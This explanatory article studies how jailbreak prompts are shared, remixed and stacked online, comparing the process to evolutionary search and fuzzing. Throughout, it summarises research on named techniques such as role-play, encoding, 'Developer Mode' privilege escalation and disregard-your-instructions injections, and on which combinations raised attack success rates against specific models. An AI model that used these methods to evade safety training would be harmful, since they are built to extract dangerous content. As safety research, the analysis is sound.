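# How jailbreak prompts are remixed, and how far the process resembles evolutionary search

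## Jailbreak prompts and the idea of evolutionary search

A jailbreak prompt is a message written to make an AI chatbot answer a request it was safety-trained to refuse. People post these prompts on forums and websites, where others copy them, reword them and combine parts of different ones. The best known are the DAN prompts, which tell ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. Since 2023, researchers have also written programs that produce jailbreak prompts. Two of them, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, start with prompts written by people, make altered copies, test the copies on a chatbot and use the ones that work to make more.

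Computer scientists call this kind of procedure evolutionary search, after the biological process it imitates. What users do on forums looks similar, since prompts also multiply and change there, and the better ones presumably spread. Whether the similarity is more than superficial depends on how the prompts work and what counts as evolution.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) explains that the model can pick up biased and toxic material from this text. Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people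 compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes both stages as ways to curb harmful output.

This training gives the model a tendency to refuse that depends heavily on how a request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model the same technical question about igniting fireworks material in two wordings. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it opened with a blunt demand to be told how to do it. Models may also refuse harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* gives the example of asking where to shoot a good photo.

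With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe-completion training. Two scoring models rate each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the scores. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, while general information or a safer alternative can still get a high reward. Yuan and colleagues found that this improved safety on requests with both innocent and harmful uses and kept it about level on openly malicious ones. Safety work has traditionally relied most on training models to refuse, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), but a growing line of research now also trains them to give explanations and safer alternatives.

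No set of training examples can cover everything a model has read, and Peláez-González and colleagues point out that the model's behaviour becomes unpredictable where the examples leave gaps. Jailbreak prompts are attempts to exploit those gaps, or to make a forbidden request look like a permitted one. According to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute found safeguards improving over two years of testing but could still get past those of every system it tried.

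### Template, question and technique

Most jailbreak prompts that circulate have two parts, which Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the template and the question in *GPTFUZZER*. The question is the user's specific request, which the model would normally decline. The template is the text around it, with a slot for the question, like the blank for the recipient's name in a form letter.

The template is the part worth copying because anyone can put a new question in its slot. *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) worked with 77 templates and 100 questions, which combine into 7,700 different prompts. Some jailbreak prompts have no slot because their wording depends on one particular question. Yu and colleagues left those out of their starting set, since each would have needed rewriting by hand for every new question.

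Inside a template (or applied to the question itself) there are one or more techniques. Five kinds come up again and again:

- Role-play gives the model a character and asks it to answer as that character.
- Hypothetical framing presents the request as fiction, a thought experiment or a classroom exercise.
- Encoding disguises the wording of the question in a form that the model can still read.
- Language switching puts the question, or asks for the answer, in another language, often one that safety training covered thinly.
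- Output-format demands prescribe how the answer must begin or what shape it must take, which leaves less room for a refusal.

This is one grouping among several. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreak strategies into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation, and also covers data poisoning. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), a group convened by the industry consortium MLCommons, separate prompts that override the model's policy, prompts that vary the wording but keep the meaning, manipulations of encoding and formatting, and composite prompts.

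Maple and colleagues also require that every prompt fall into exactly one category. This is sensible for a benchmark because it keeps different organisations' results comparable, but it hides stacking, the use of several techniques in one prompt, from anyone studying remixing. For example, a prompt that wraps a role-play around a hypothetical case and then requires a certain format belongs in three categories. Peláez-González and colleagues reserve a class of "mixed attacks" for methods that exploit more than one weakness. If remixing works anything like evolution, one would expect to see the resemblance in stacked prompts, because they can combine techniques from different ancestors.

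### Variation, inheritance and selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the requirements for evolution in a form general enough to apply outside biology. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls his statement perhaps the most commonly cited summary. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) bases Darwin's scheme on three principles: individuals in a population differ from one another, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. A later wording by Lewontin, quoted in the book chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, names the conditions as variation, heredity and differential fitness, and treats the three together as necessary and sufficient.

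Lewontin's conditions for evolution don't require genes. He wrote that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve", and he counted cultural inheritance among the mechanisms that would suffice. Jailbreak templates qualify in principle because they differ, people reproduce them, and a copy usually keeps most of the original's wording.

Lewontin also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. A jailbreak template can likewise succeed by leaving more copies than other templates, even if those templates stay on the forum.

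The inheritance condition requires offspring to share their parents' fitness, which similar wording does not guarantee. If small edits to a working template usually broke it, the edited copies would resemble their parents but succeed no more often than any other prompt, so selecting good parents would not help.

Programmers turned these principles into a method for solving problems. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each a fitness score. It then applies three operations, which *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* describes in their standard form. Crossover combines parts of two candidates into a new one. Mutation randomly changes a single candidate. Selection pools the new candidates with the old ones and keeps the fittest for the next round.

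To illustrate the operations with a harmless example, suppose a group of readers shares prompts that ask a chatbot for a short story about a lighthouse keeper. They start with three prompts. In each round, they write two new prompts based on the ones they have, rate the resulting stories from 1 to 10, and keep the three prompts with the highest average ratings.

| Version | What it asks for | Where it comes from | Rating | What happens to it |
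|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A story about a lighthouse keeper | Start | 4 | Dropped in round 1 |
| B | The same, told by the keeper's dog | Start | 7 | Kept |
| C | The same as A, in ten sentences | Start | 6 | Dropped in round 2 |
| D | Told by the dog, in ten sentences | Round 1: crossover of B and C | 8 | Kept |
| E | In ten sentences, all in rhyme | Round 1: mutation of C | 3 | Dropped in round 1 |
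| F | Version D with a storm in the middle | Round 2: mutation of D | 9 | Kept |
| G | Version B with a dog that dislikes the keeper | Round 2: mutation of B | 5 | Dropped in round 2 |

The three versions in use average 5.7 at the start, 7 after the first round and 8 after the second. Version C is gone by the end, but D and F still have its ten-sentence limit, along with the dog from B. If the readers had drawn lots to decide which versions to keep, there would still have been variation and inheritance, but no selection. Any improvement would have had to come from the readers' skill at writing new versions.

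The example also blurs two meanings of fitness. For a biologist, fitness is reproductive success. In an evolutionary algorithm, it is a score that the program uses to allocate offspring. The readers agreed to use their ratings the same way. Nobody enforces such an agreement on a forum, where people may copy a prompt because it is funny, short or at the top of the page. A crowd can therefore produce plenty of evolution in the biologist's sense while being rather bad at finding prompts that work.

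### Fuzzing

GPTFuzzer takes its name from fuzzing, a way of testing software. On a stormy night in the late 1980s, a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line, and rain on the line added stray characters to what he typed. Those characters kept crashing ordinary programs. He and two others then wrote a program called fuzz, which produces streams of random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard Unix utilities, such as text editors and mail programs. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) reports that between about a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung on each of the six systems tested broadly. *Communications of the ACM* published the work in December 1990, the date that most accounts give for the start of fuzzing.

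That first fuzzer was not an evolutionary search. It had no starting inputs to alter, and one random string owed nothing to the success of the string before it. (The word "seed" does occur in the paper, but there it means the number that starts a random-number generator.) Later fuzzers work on a pool of inputs, and Yu and colleagues describe their procedure in four steps:

1. Seed: the tester supplies one or more starting inputs.
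2. Select: the fuzzer picks an input from the pool.
3. Mutate: the fuzzer changes that input to make a new one.
4. Run: the fuzzer feeds the new input to the software, and adds it to the pool if the software crashes or does something that no earlier input made it do.

The fuzzer then returns to the second step and repeats the cycle, often for days.

*A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing* (2019) distinguishes fuzzers that alter the supplied inputs blindly from evolutionary ones, which rank inputs by a fitness function and mutate the best. The usual fitness function is coverage, a measure of how much of the program's code an input causes to run. AFL, short for american fuzzy lop, made this approach popular after its release in 2013. *Registered Report* (2022), a study of AFL's design, describes a consensus among fuzzing researchers on improving that one tool. In the tool's documentation,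 *american fuzzy lop*, Zalewski calls AFL's core a genetic algorithm. AFL keeps a mutated file when the file triggers a transition in the program that AFL has not recorded before, and it periodically discards files that newer finds have made redundant.

An outside attacker who tries prompts through a chatbot's website sees only the answers and cannot measure coverage, meaning which parts of the model a prompt affected. GPTFuzzer and the crowd work under the same restriction, so both depend entirely on judging whether an answer counts as a success.

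### Attack success rate and the judge

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak prompt by its attack success rate, the share of forbidden questions that the prompt gets the target model to answer. A template that gets answers to 30 out of 100 questions has an attack success rate of 30 percent. This figure means little without a comparison, because some models answer some forbidden questions with no template at all. Maple and colleagues therefore ask for a paired test, in which the model gets the questions first without the template and then with it. If the model already answered 10 of the 100 without the template, the template has raised the rate by at most 20 percentage points.

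Someone or something has to decide whether a response counts as an answer. In fuzzing this is easy. According to UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the web page of Miller's project, a program fails if it crashes or hangs and passes otherwise, even if its response makes no sense. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, call the mechanism that makes this decision the bug oracle. The counterpart for a chatbot is the judge, which has to read the response because a model may agree to help and then write nothing useful, or open with a warning and then give full instructions. Since safe-completion training was introduced, many answers have also fallen in between, with general information but no usable detail.

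*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* lists four kinds of automatic judge that researchers have used:

- A text-matching rule looks for certain phrases in the answer. It is fast, but crude and prone to error.
- A toxicity rater scores how offensive the language is, though dangerous instructions can be perfectly polite.
- A large language model can read the answer and give a verdict. This costs more, and the verdict can shift with the choice and order of the examples that the judge receives.
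- A smaller model can learn the task from answers that people have already labelled, which is the route that Yu and colleagues took.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Failure First's *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* compared keyword rules with a language model as judge, and the language model confirmed only 20.1 percent of the successes that the rules had counted. At that ratio, a reported attack success rate of 50 percent would fall to about 10 percent. The exact figure should be treated with caution, because Failure First is a small independent project and its own judge can also make mistakes. But anyone comparing attack success rates from two papers first needs to know whether they used similar judges.

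A bad judge does more damage in an evolutionary search because its scores also determine which prompts are used to produce new ones. If the judge is too lenient, the pool fills with prompts that score well but get nothing useful out of the model. On a forum, each user judges prompts by their own standard, usually by trying a single question.

Success also depends on the target. *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* used GPTFuzzer to collect 300 prompts that jailbroke one version of Meta's Llama 2 running without a system message (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation). When the experimenters added a long system message, only 21 still worked. Lewontin's second principle allows for this, since it refers to survival and reproduction "in different environments". A prompt's fitness exists only relative to a particular model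 and setting, and companies keep changing both.

### Three tests for the crowd

A textbook evolutionary algorithm makes random changes and uses selection to test whether they helped. People who edit jailbreak prompts on forums, by contrast, make deliberate changes. They have seen the refusal, have some theory of what caused it, and rewrite the part they suspect.

This does not rule out the comparison, because Lewontin's principles require variation but don't restrict its source. Deliberate changes may even speed up a search. Zalewski notes that blind, random mutations are very unlikely to reach some parts of a program. A person who understands why a prompt failed can skip thousands of useless attempts. But deliberate changes also make the evidence harder to interpret. If jailbreak prompts improve over time, the cause may be selection or clever authors, and the improvement alone is not enough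 to determine which.

It helps, then, to split the question into three tests, each of which the crowd could pass or fail separately.

The first test is whether people copy prompts with changes. Passing it requires families of prompts that are not identical but whose wording is too similar for coincidence. If people only reposted exact copies, there would be no variation, and if they invented each prompt independently, the prompts would vary but nothing would be inherited.

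The second question is whether people copy successful prompts more than unsuccessful ones. Answering it requires a count of copies and an independent measure of how well each prompt works, because if popularity were the measure of success, the answer would always be yes.

The third question is whether later prompts work better than the earlier ones they came from. A fair comparison uses the same target model, questions and judge for both. Comparing results from different times can hide an improvement if a company has retrained its model against prompts already in circulation. A new template may do no better on the current model than its ancestor did on the old one a year earlier, but still work much better than that ancestor would today.

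## Why combining techniques can work, and what it costs

Recombining jailbreak techniques is useful only if a prompt that combines several of them can work better than the prompts they came from. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a prominent account of why jailbreaks work, gives some reason to expect this. It traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training and tests techniques singly and together.

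### Two weaknesses of safety training

Wei and colleagues call one of the weaknesses competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can put these aims in conflict. An output-format demand does this by requiring the answer to open with cheerful agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, and training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions. A refusal would then be an implausible continuation, because people rarely refuse right after agreeing. GPT-4 answered 22 percent of forbidden questions with the agreeable opening, but only 6 percent when the experimenters replaced it with a plain greeting.

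The other weakness, which they call mismatched generalization, is that safety training leaves gaps. A model may be able to read a question that is encoded or written in an uncommon language without having learned to refuse questions in that form.

Peláez-González and colleagues treat these two causes as a hypothesis and add a third, lack of robustness, meaning that safety training covered a kind of harmful request but with so few examples that small changes to the wording can defeat it. Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data, so they could support their account only indirectly, by designing techniques based on it and testing them.

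If the account is right, one technique could work where another of a different kind fails. An encoding may keep the model from treating a question as one it should refuse. If that fails, a prescribed opening still makes a refusal less likely. Combining two encodings would presumably help less, since both depend on the same gap in training.

### What simple arithmetic predicts

Suppose one technique gets a model to answer 20 percent of forbidden questions and another gets it to answer 30 percent. If the two succeed independently and either is enough on its own, a prompt containing both fails only where both fail, or on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of the questions. The combined success rate is 44 percent.

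Both assumptions are doubtful. Some questions are easier to get answered than others, whatever the technique. The combination succeeds on only 30 percent of questions if the stronger technique works on every question the weaker one works on, and on 50 percent if the two never work on the same question.

Either technique may also no longer be enough once the two share a prompt. An added technique can make a message look more suspicious, or so confusing that the model loses track of the question. Techniques can also enable each other, in which case the success rate can exceed 50 percent. That figure is still a useful benchmark because it is the most anyone could achieve by trying the two techniques in separate messages, so a combined prompt that exceeds it has gained something from the combination itself.

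### Combinations against their parts

In spring 2023, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a control without any technique, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their main test used 32 questions drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They read every response themselves and marked it as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear.

Their basic combination joined three techniques: an agreeable opening, a ban on phrases typical of refusals, and an encoding. A larger version added rules about writing style, and the largest also asked for website-style content and more formatting. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered. The "if independent" column applies the calculation above to the scores for the three techniques used alone.

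| Model | Opening alone | Phrase ban alone | Encoding alone | If independent | All three | Plus style rules | Plus website and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 25 | 34 | 61 | 56 | 69 | 94 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0 | 16 | 38 | 48 | 66 | 84 | 81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | 28 | 3 | 50 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The basic combination did slightly worse on GPT-4 than would be expected if the techniques succeeded independently, but better than that on Claude v1.3. There it got answers to 21 of the 32 questions, while the three techniques in separate messages could have covered at most 17, the sum of their individual scores. A margin of four questions is slim evidence, though.

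The encoding, which can apply to both the question and the answer, is a stronger case of techniques enabling each other. GPT-4 answered 9 percent of the questions when only the question was encoded, 6 percent when only the answer had to be, and 34 percent when both were. For Claude v1.3, the figures were 0, 3 and 38 percent. Wei and colleagues infer that what a model has already written influences whether it goes on to refuse, and that this influence is weaker when the model writes in encoded text.

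Adding techniques did not always help. The last additions raised the score on GPT-4 from 69 to 94 percent but lowered the score on Claude v1.3 by one question. On a second set of 317 questions, which the experimenters had not looked at while designing the prompts, the largest combination scored 93 percent on GPT-4 and 87 percent on Claude v1.3. Without the last additions, it scored 86 and 89 percent, respectively.

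The combination that worked best on GPT-4 was almost useless on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model from the same company. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the encoding, so nearly all its responses to the combinations were unclear. It even got a harmless test question wrong when the experimenters put it in the same form. An ordinary role-play prompt from a public website got the same model to answer 97 percent of the forbidden questions.

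That role-play prompt, known as AIM, came from Jailbreak Chat, a site where users shared and rated jailbreak prompts. It combines a character, instructions to ignore morality and a required label before each answer. It scored 75 percent on GPT-4 and zero on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play. Evil Confidant, another prompt from the site, combines much the same kinds of technique and ranked first by the site's "JB score". It scored zero on both models, so the kinds of technique in a prompt aren't enough to determine how well it works.

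All three models are long obsolete, and their scores are only of historical interest. A more recent but much cruder test supports the same conclusion. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) combined an educational framing, an expert role and a demand that the model assess its own answer, and tested the combination on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download.

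The educational framing alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harmful request, or 14.3 percent. Adding the expert role raised this to two categories, and adding the self-assessment instead raised it to five. All three techniques together also reached five, so the third added nothing to the best pair. Shida and colleagues attribute the gains to overload: the model, in their view, is too busy with the extra tasks to apply its safety rules. They did not test that mechanism directly, and they give no separate scores for the expert role or the self-assessment. Their figures therefore can't show whether the best pair beat the sum of its parts. (WildTeaming, a program that collects techniques from real chats, has separately tested how many to combine.)

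### Composite attacks in 2026

Professional testers now assemble stacked prompts in bulk. For the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques and sorted them by the job that each does in a prompt:

- A core strategy carries the forbidden question and can work as a jailbreak prompt by itself. One example is a fictional technical document with a gap for the model to fill. There are 23 of these.
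- An augmentation supports the attack without carrying the question. The 21 examples include personas, appeals to false authority and invented earlier exchanges in which the model complied.
- A transformation changes the form of the content, for instance by encoding it or turning text into an image. There are 17.
- A follow-up is a fixed message that the tester sends after the first reply, such as a request for more detail. There are six.

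Timm and colleagues call any combination of two or more techniques a composite. They started each one with a core strategy and could add augmentations, one transformation and a follow-up. They never used two transformations at once because the model often could not interpret the result. Even with this limit, the techniques can be combined into more than 100 million prompts.

Most of the techniques came from papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers. The testers usually kept the idea but reworded it, because companies tend to block the exact text of widely shared prompts. Comparing the wording of prompts would miss this kind of inheritance, because two prompts can use the same trick with hardly a phrase in common.

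In July 2026, the testers ran 1,000 randomly assembled prompts and 500 that an experienced attacker had assembled by hand. They counted a prompt as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the questions in one of five dangerous fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The table shows how many were universal.

| Target model | Of 1,000 random prompts | Of 500 expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
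| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert prompts were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. Both groups stacked techniques from the same pool, so the expert's advantage came from choosing and matching them well. The expert relied on a few techniques with a good record, while the random prompts also included some that made no difference or lowered the success rate. The expert's choices mostly strengthened attacks where random prompts already had some success, and they did not get past the two most robust models.

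Timm and colleagues write that jailbreaks "often become more effective when multiple techniques are combined". Their scores for individual techniques aren't a direct test of this, because each score compares random prompts that include a technique with random prompts that lack it, rather than comparing a composite with its core strategy alone. The testers also left out methods that keep revising a prompt in response to the model's answers, so the results concern combination without automated search.

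### The jailbreak tax

The automatic judges in the FAR.AI tests checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Earlier research had found that leaving out correctness can make a large difference. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a claim that translating questions into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43 percent of the time against GPT-4. The original paper printed the promising start of an answer about explosives. When Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment and read the answers to the end, they found no information that anyone could act on.

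They therefore built a judge, StrongREJECT, that gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by averaging two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. A low score can mean either that the model was unwilling to help or that the jailbreak had made it less able to. To separate the two, they tested 37 jailbreaks where willingness was not an issue. They put forbidden questions to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, and harmless exam questions to GPT-4o.

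In both experiments, the jailbreaks that ordinary models refused least often tended to produce worse answers. This may be partly an artefact, because the experimenters detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. If a jailbreak turned the answer into gibberish, the search would count it as a success, and the quality score would also fall. But many of the jailbreaks do lower the quality of answers, however refusals are counted.

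In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss and defined it as the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears once a jailbreak has got past the refusal. If a model normally gets 90 percent of questions right but only 45 percent of its jailbroken answers are correct, the tax is 50 percent. The calculation excludes refusals.

Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, which are hard to find for bomb-making, so Nikolić and colleagues used harmless math and biology questions. They made models refuse these questions, through either instructions or extra training, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. In another test, they reworded math problems to be about things like bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would make it refuse.

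Eight kinds of attack reduced the model's accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92 percent, and attacks with similar success rates often reduced it by very different amounts. Telling the model to ignore its ban on a subject did not reduce accuracy, so the losses came from particular jailbreaks and were not an inevitable result of the safety training.

The largest losses came from PAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another answers it. Yet Souly and colleagues had ranked PAIR among the most effective jailbreaks they tested. Both findings can be true because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. Rewriting may also change the question, although Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the program to change only the surrounding text.

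### How the cost changes with stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 lost less accuracy when jailbroken, but more recent evidence from Claude models contradicts this. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, many of them stacked, on five models. Most of the jailbreaks came from professional testers or from people who had submitted them to Anthropic for a reward. The average loss of accuracy fell from 33.1 percent for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7 percent for Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting. At that setting, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five biology tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

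Much of the difference comes from encodings. Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not, much as GPT-4 could follow an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. With role-play and similar techniques, every model above Haiku 4.5 lost less than 10 percent of its accuracy.

The two papers differ in more than the models they used. Zhu and colleagues posed each question in ten ways under every jailbreak and kept the best result, which lowers the measured loss. Their jailbreaks were also fixed templates, whereas PAIR writes a new prompt for every question. It is unclear how much each difference contributed.

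Stacking techniques still tends to reduce accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell further when a jailbreak added more text, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The relationship also held among jailbreaks without encodings. Length is only a rough guide to the number of techniques, but each technique adds some text.

The average loss also varied with the type of task. It was 21.8 percent on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on the one that demanded the least. Zhu and colleagues consider this pattern only suggestive because they had only five tests. In a preliminary trial on a longer task that required the model to act on its own, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 percent. The tax shrinks considerably in more capable models, and testers can no longer count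 on it to make jailbreaks harmless, but Timm and colleagues go too far when they cite this research as showing that it "disappears."

The tax can reverse the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose the two techniques together get answers to 44 percent of the questions, but only 60 percent of those answers are usable. The combination then gets usable answers to 26 percent of the questions. The better technique alone gets 30 percent if all its answers are usable, so the combination does better only if more than 68 percent of its answers are usable.

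As a rough illustration, putting Zhu and colleagues' average losses into the same calculation lowers the 44 percent to 29 percent for Haiku 4.5 and 41 percent for Opus 4.6, so stacking would be worthwhile on Opus 4.6, the stronger model, but not on Haiku 4.5. The real figures could be quite different. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is an imperfect measure of how useful a model's answers to forbidden questions would be, and Zhu and colleagues measured the loss separately from whether a jailbreak would get past current safeguards. The usable share may also vary from question to question. A forum user who checks only whether the model refused would still prefer the stacked prompt on both models.

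## Archives of shared prompts and chat logs

Forums and prompt-sharing websites preserve the jailbreak templates people share, and chat logs preserve the prompts they actually send to a model. Both kinds of record can help show whether people copy prompts with changes, whether successful prompts are copied more, and whether later versions work better.

### A year of posted prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (9.3 percent) were jailbreaks.

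The researchers identified jailbreak prompts mostly by users' own labels, such as a "jailbreak" tag. As a check, three people separately labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones, and agreed almost perfectly. These labels indicate what a prompt was for but not whether it worked. People have little reason to post a prompt that failed when they tried it, so some selection probably took place before the prompts reached the archive.

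### Sorting prompts into families

Shen and colleagues used edit distance to find prompts that were copies of others. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. For example, turning "The dog kept the light" into "The cat kept the light" takes three substitutions. A common way to get a similarity score is to divide the distance by the length of the longer text, here 22 characters, and subtract the result from 1. These two sentences score 0.86, and identical texts score 1.

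Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreak prompts, almost a million pairs, and linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5. Only about 4,500 pairs were similar enough. A clustering program then divided this network into 131 prompt families, which they call jailbreak communities, with many links inside each family and few between families. The number of families depends on the 0.5 threshold, which the researchers chose after looking at the spread of the scores, but not much on the clustering method, since three other methods gave between 127 and 140.

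Two people are very unlikely to write the same several hundred words independently, so the prompts in a family almost certainly have a common origin, even though they differ from one another. The ten most characteristic words of one large family include AIM, the name of the role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat, and other names such as UCAR and RayX. People seem to have kept the text and renamed the character. This is good evidence that people change prompts as they copy them.

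It is harder to establish who copied whom, because similarity alone doesn't show which prompt came first. Dates help, but the earliest prompt in the archive may not be the first one written, and two similar prompts may both come from a third on a private server. The clustering also puts each prompt in exactly one family, so a prompt made from halves of two others would be grouped with whichever it resembled more, or with neither. Edit distance is therefore much better for finding mutation than crossover.

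### From DAN to Developer Mode

The oldest large family, which Shen and colleagues named "Basic", contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. They first found it on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and variants began to appear in other Reddit sections and on Discord about a month later. The prompts mainly use role-play and repeatedly state that DAN does not have to follow the rules.

The "Advanced" family appeared on February 8. Its most typical prompt keeps the idea of a second identity that company policy does not bind, the claim that this identity can do anything, and a penalty for refusing. In the typical Basic prompt the penalty is a loss of points, and in the Advanced one it is a threat to disable the model. Shen and colleagues list four kinds of technique in the newer family:

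- Prompt injection tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- Privilege escalation claims that the model is running in a special "Developer Mode" with fewer restrictions.
- Deception gives a false explanation of why the model has never heard of this mode.
- Mandatory answers require the model to make something up if it does not know.

The typical Advanced prompt also makes an output-format demand, for one ordinary and one unrestricted answer to every question. With all these additions, the average length rose from 426 tokens in the Basic family to 934 in the Advanced one. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

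Shen and colleagues did not trace any Advanced prompt back to a Basic one, although the pattern looks like a line of descent in which techniques accumulate. Nearly all of the Advanced family's ten most characteristic terms are about developer mode. DAN's name is not among them, but it is among the top ten for Basic and three other large families.

However, the method could easily have missed the connection. If the similarity score uses the scaling described above, the method can miss a descendant that more than doubles in length, even if it keeps all of the original text. For example, if someone copied a 426-token prompt in full and added 508 tokens, the two prompts would score only about 0.46, which is too low for a link.

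The Advanced family also circulated alongside the Basic one for eight months instead of replacing it. The Basic family disappeared in October 2023, possibly because OpenAI had blocked it. By then other families had used DAN in different ways. The typical prompt of the "Virtualization" family, which appeared on February 28, puts DAN in a fictional world and prescribes a two-answer format. This could be a crossover of existing prompts, or one writer who knew the tricks could have added them to a DAN prompt from memory.

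### Votes and techniques on Jailbreak Chat

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied a single source more closely, using 78 jailbreak prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat that covered February 11 to April 27, 2023. Shen and colleagues' archive includes 79 prompts from the same site, so the two studies share some evidence.

Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, had created the site early that year. According to *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), he filled it with prompts from Reddit and other forums and some of his own. Visitors could add prompts, try other people's, and vote them up or down based on how well they worked.

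Of the places where people shared prompts, Jailbreak Chat probably most resembled an evolutionary algorithm with a fitness score. But visitors tested prompts with whatever questions they liked, and an old vote could reflect success on a model that had since changed. Evil Confidant, which ranked first on the site when Wei and colleagues ran their tests, scored zero on GPT-4. Metz also reported that it worked only occasionally on the newly released GPT-4. It may have ranked first because it worked well on the older model.

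Three of the researchers classified the prompts independently, compared results and agreed on ten patterns, which they grouped into three types. The first type, pretending, changes the setting of the conversation, for instance through role-play. The second, attention shifting, changes the task, for instance from answering a question to continuing a text. The third, privilege escalation, is meant to lift the restrictions directly, as in the Developer Mode prompts. Liu and colleagues found pretending in 97 percent of the prompts, privilege escalation in 18 percent and attention shifting in 6 percent.

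These shares add up to more than 100 percent because many prompts combine techniques. The number of test runs per pattern implies that the average prompt matched two of the ten patterns. Of the 78 prompts, it implies that 70 used role-play and 62 made the model responsible for something, so at least 54 did both. Common descent would explain why this pair was so frequent, but many people may also have found the obvious combination independently.

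Counts like these depend on the choice of categories. *SoK* (2026), a survey, re-sorts the same patterns and splits the attention-shifting ones across several unrelated classes.

Liu and colleagues tested every jailbreak prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with 40 forbidden questions, five times each, and judged the answers by hand. GPT-4 answered 29 percent of the time without a jailbreak prompt and 75 percent with one. Both figures are too high because GPT-4 refused nothing in two of the eight fields, political campaigning and government decisions. Without those fields, the rates are 5 and 66 percent.

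The two most successful patterns, both types of privilege escalation, succeeded about 93 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for role-play. Liu and colleagues attribute this to combining privilege escalation with pretending. However, one of the two patterns occurred in only two prompts and the other in ten, and the researchers did not test the parts of these prompts separately.

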